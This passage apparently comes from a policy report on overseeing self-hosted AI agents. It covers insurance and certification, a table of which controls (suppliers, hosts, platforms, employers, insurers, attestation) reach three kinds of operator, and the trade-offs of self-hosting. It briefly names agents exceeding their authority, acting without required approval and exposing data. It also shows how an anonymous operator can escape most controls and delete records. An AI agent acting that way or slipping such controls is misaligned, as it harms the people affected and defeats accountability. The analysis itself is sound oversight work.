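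Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites research by the broker Willis that found a similar shift in professional liability insurance. Between January 2025 and January 2026, policies went from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it.

Some insurers now sell separate cover for AI liability. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a policy launched in November for small and medium-sized American businesses. It covers incidents in which an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or exposes data. The policy may pay for the business's own losses, claims by other people, and the cost of investigating and preserving evidence. Cowbell assesses how the business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls apply to them. A business with good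 logs and enforced approvals may therefore find it easier to get cover, although Cowbell has not published how much each factor matters.

Insurance can also depend on a certificate. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, says its certification under the AIUC-1 standard makes it possible to insure against an agent giving customers wrong information. Certification of this kind suits a vendor that sells one product to many customers, but a self-hosted agent with its own mix of skills would need a separate assessment.

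Insurers have few past claims to help them set prices. They also have no influence over people who do not buy insurance, and a hobbyist who wants to stay anonymous has little reason to buy it.

### Three operators compared

The table shows how far each mechanism reaches for three kinds of self-hosting operator.

| Mechanism | Firm using a remote model | Firm running open weights | Anonymous individual running open weights |
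|---|---|---|---|
| Harness defaults | Apply until the firm changes them | Apply until the firm changes them | Apply until the operator changes them |
| Skill vetting | Covers skills from the marketplace | Covers skills from the marketplace | Covers skills from the marketplace; a malicious operator can write their own |
| Model supplier | Can close the account and may hold prompts | No control after the download | No control after the download |
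| Server host | Can stop a rented machine | Can stop a rented machine | None if the agent runs at home |
| Platform | Can suspend the account and pursue a known company | Can suspend the account and pursue a known company | Can suspend the account, but the operator may open another |
| Employer | Can ban the agent and check work devices | Can ban the agent and check work devices | None on a private device |
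| Insurer | Can ask for logs and approvals | Can ask for logs and approvals | None without a policy |
| Remote attestation | Can cover the harness; the supplier would have to attest the model | Can cover the harness and the model | Possible, but only if the operator chooses it |

A firm that switches from a remote model to open weights escapes the model supplier's control but remains subject to the other controls. An anonymous individual can avoid nearly all of them, except the platform's power over each account. Attestation could suit an individual who wants to be trusted without giving a name, because an attestation report identifies the program but not its operator.

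### The case for self-hosting

Self-hosting can make an honest operator easier to audit. If the operator keeps its prompts, reasoning traces and an unchanged copy of the weights, an auditor can investigate a disputed email months later without depending on what a vendor chose to save.

Local models also protect the people whose messages the agent reads. A supplier that watches for misuse may see customers' addresses, complaints and medical details along with any sign of wrongdoing. dstreefkerk recommends local models as one way to keep data from suppliers, but warns that using one doesn't reduce the agent's access to files and commands or stop it from installing a malicious skill.

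Control by intermediaries also gives a few companies power over what everyone else's agents may do. When WhatsApp barred general-purpose assistants from its business tools, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, kept its own assistant on the service. Italy's competition authority had already ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the rule in Italy while it investigated. Suppliers could likewise use safety rules to disadvantage rival harnesses. They could also cut off people who need an agent because of a disability and have no quick way to appeal.

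These are good reasons not to make every operator use a hosted model. They are a weaker answer to a victim, because the operator's records help only if the operator keeps them and hands them over. A known business that refuses can lose a lawsuit or its insurance, but the anonymous operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun can delete the records and face no consequences.

Platforms could therefore require a traceable account only for risky actions, such as publishing an article about a named person. They would not need to see the agent's prompts or approve its model. Platforms would still make mistakes, so people would need a way to appeal. An agent could also avoid the rule by publishing on a site without that rule.
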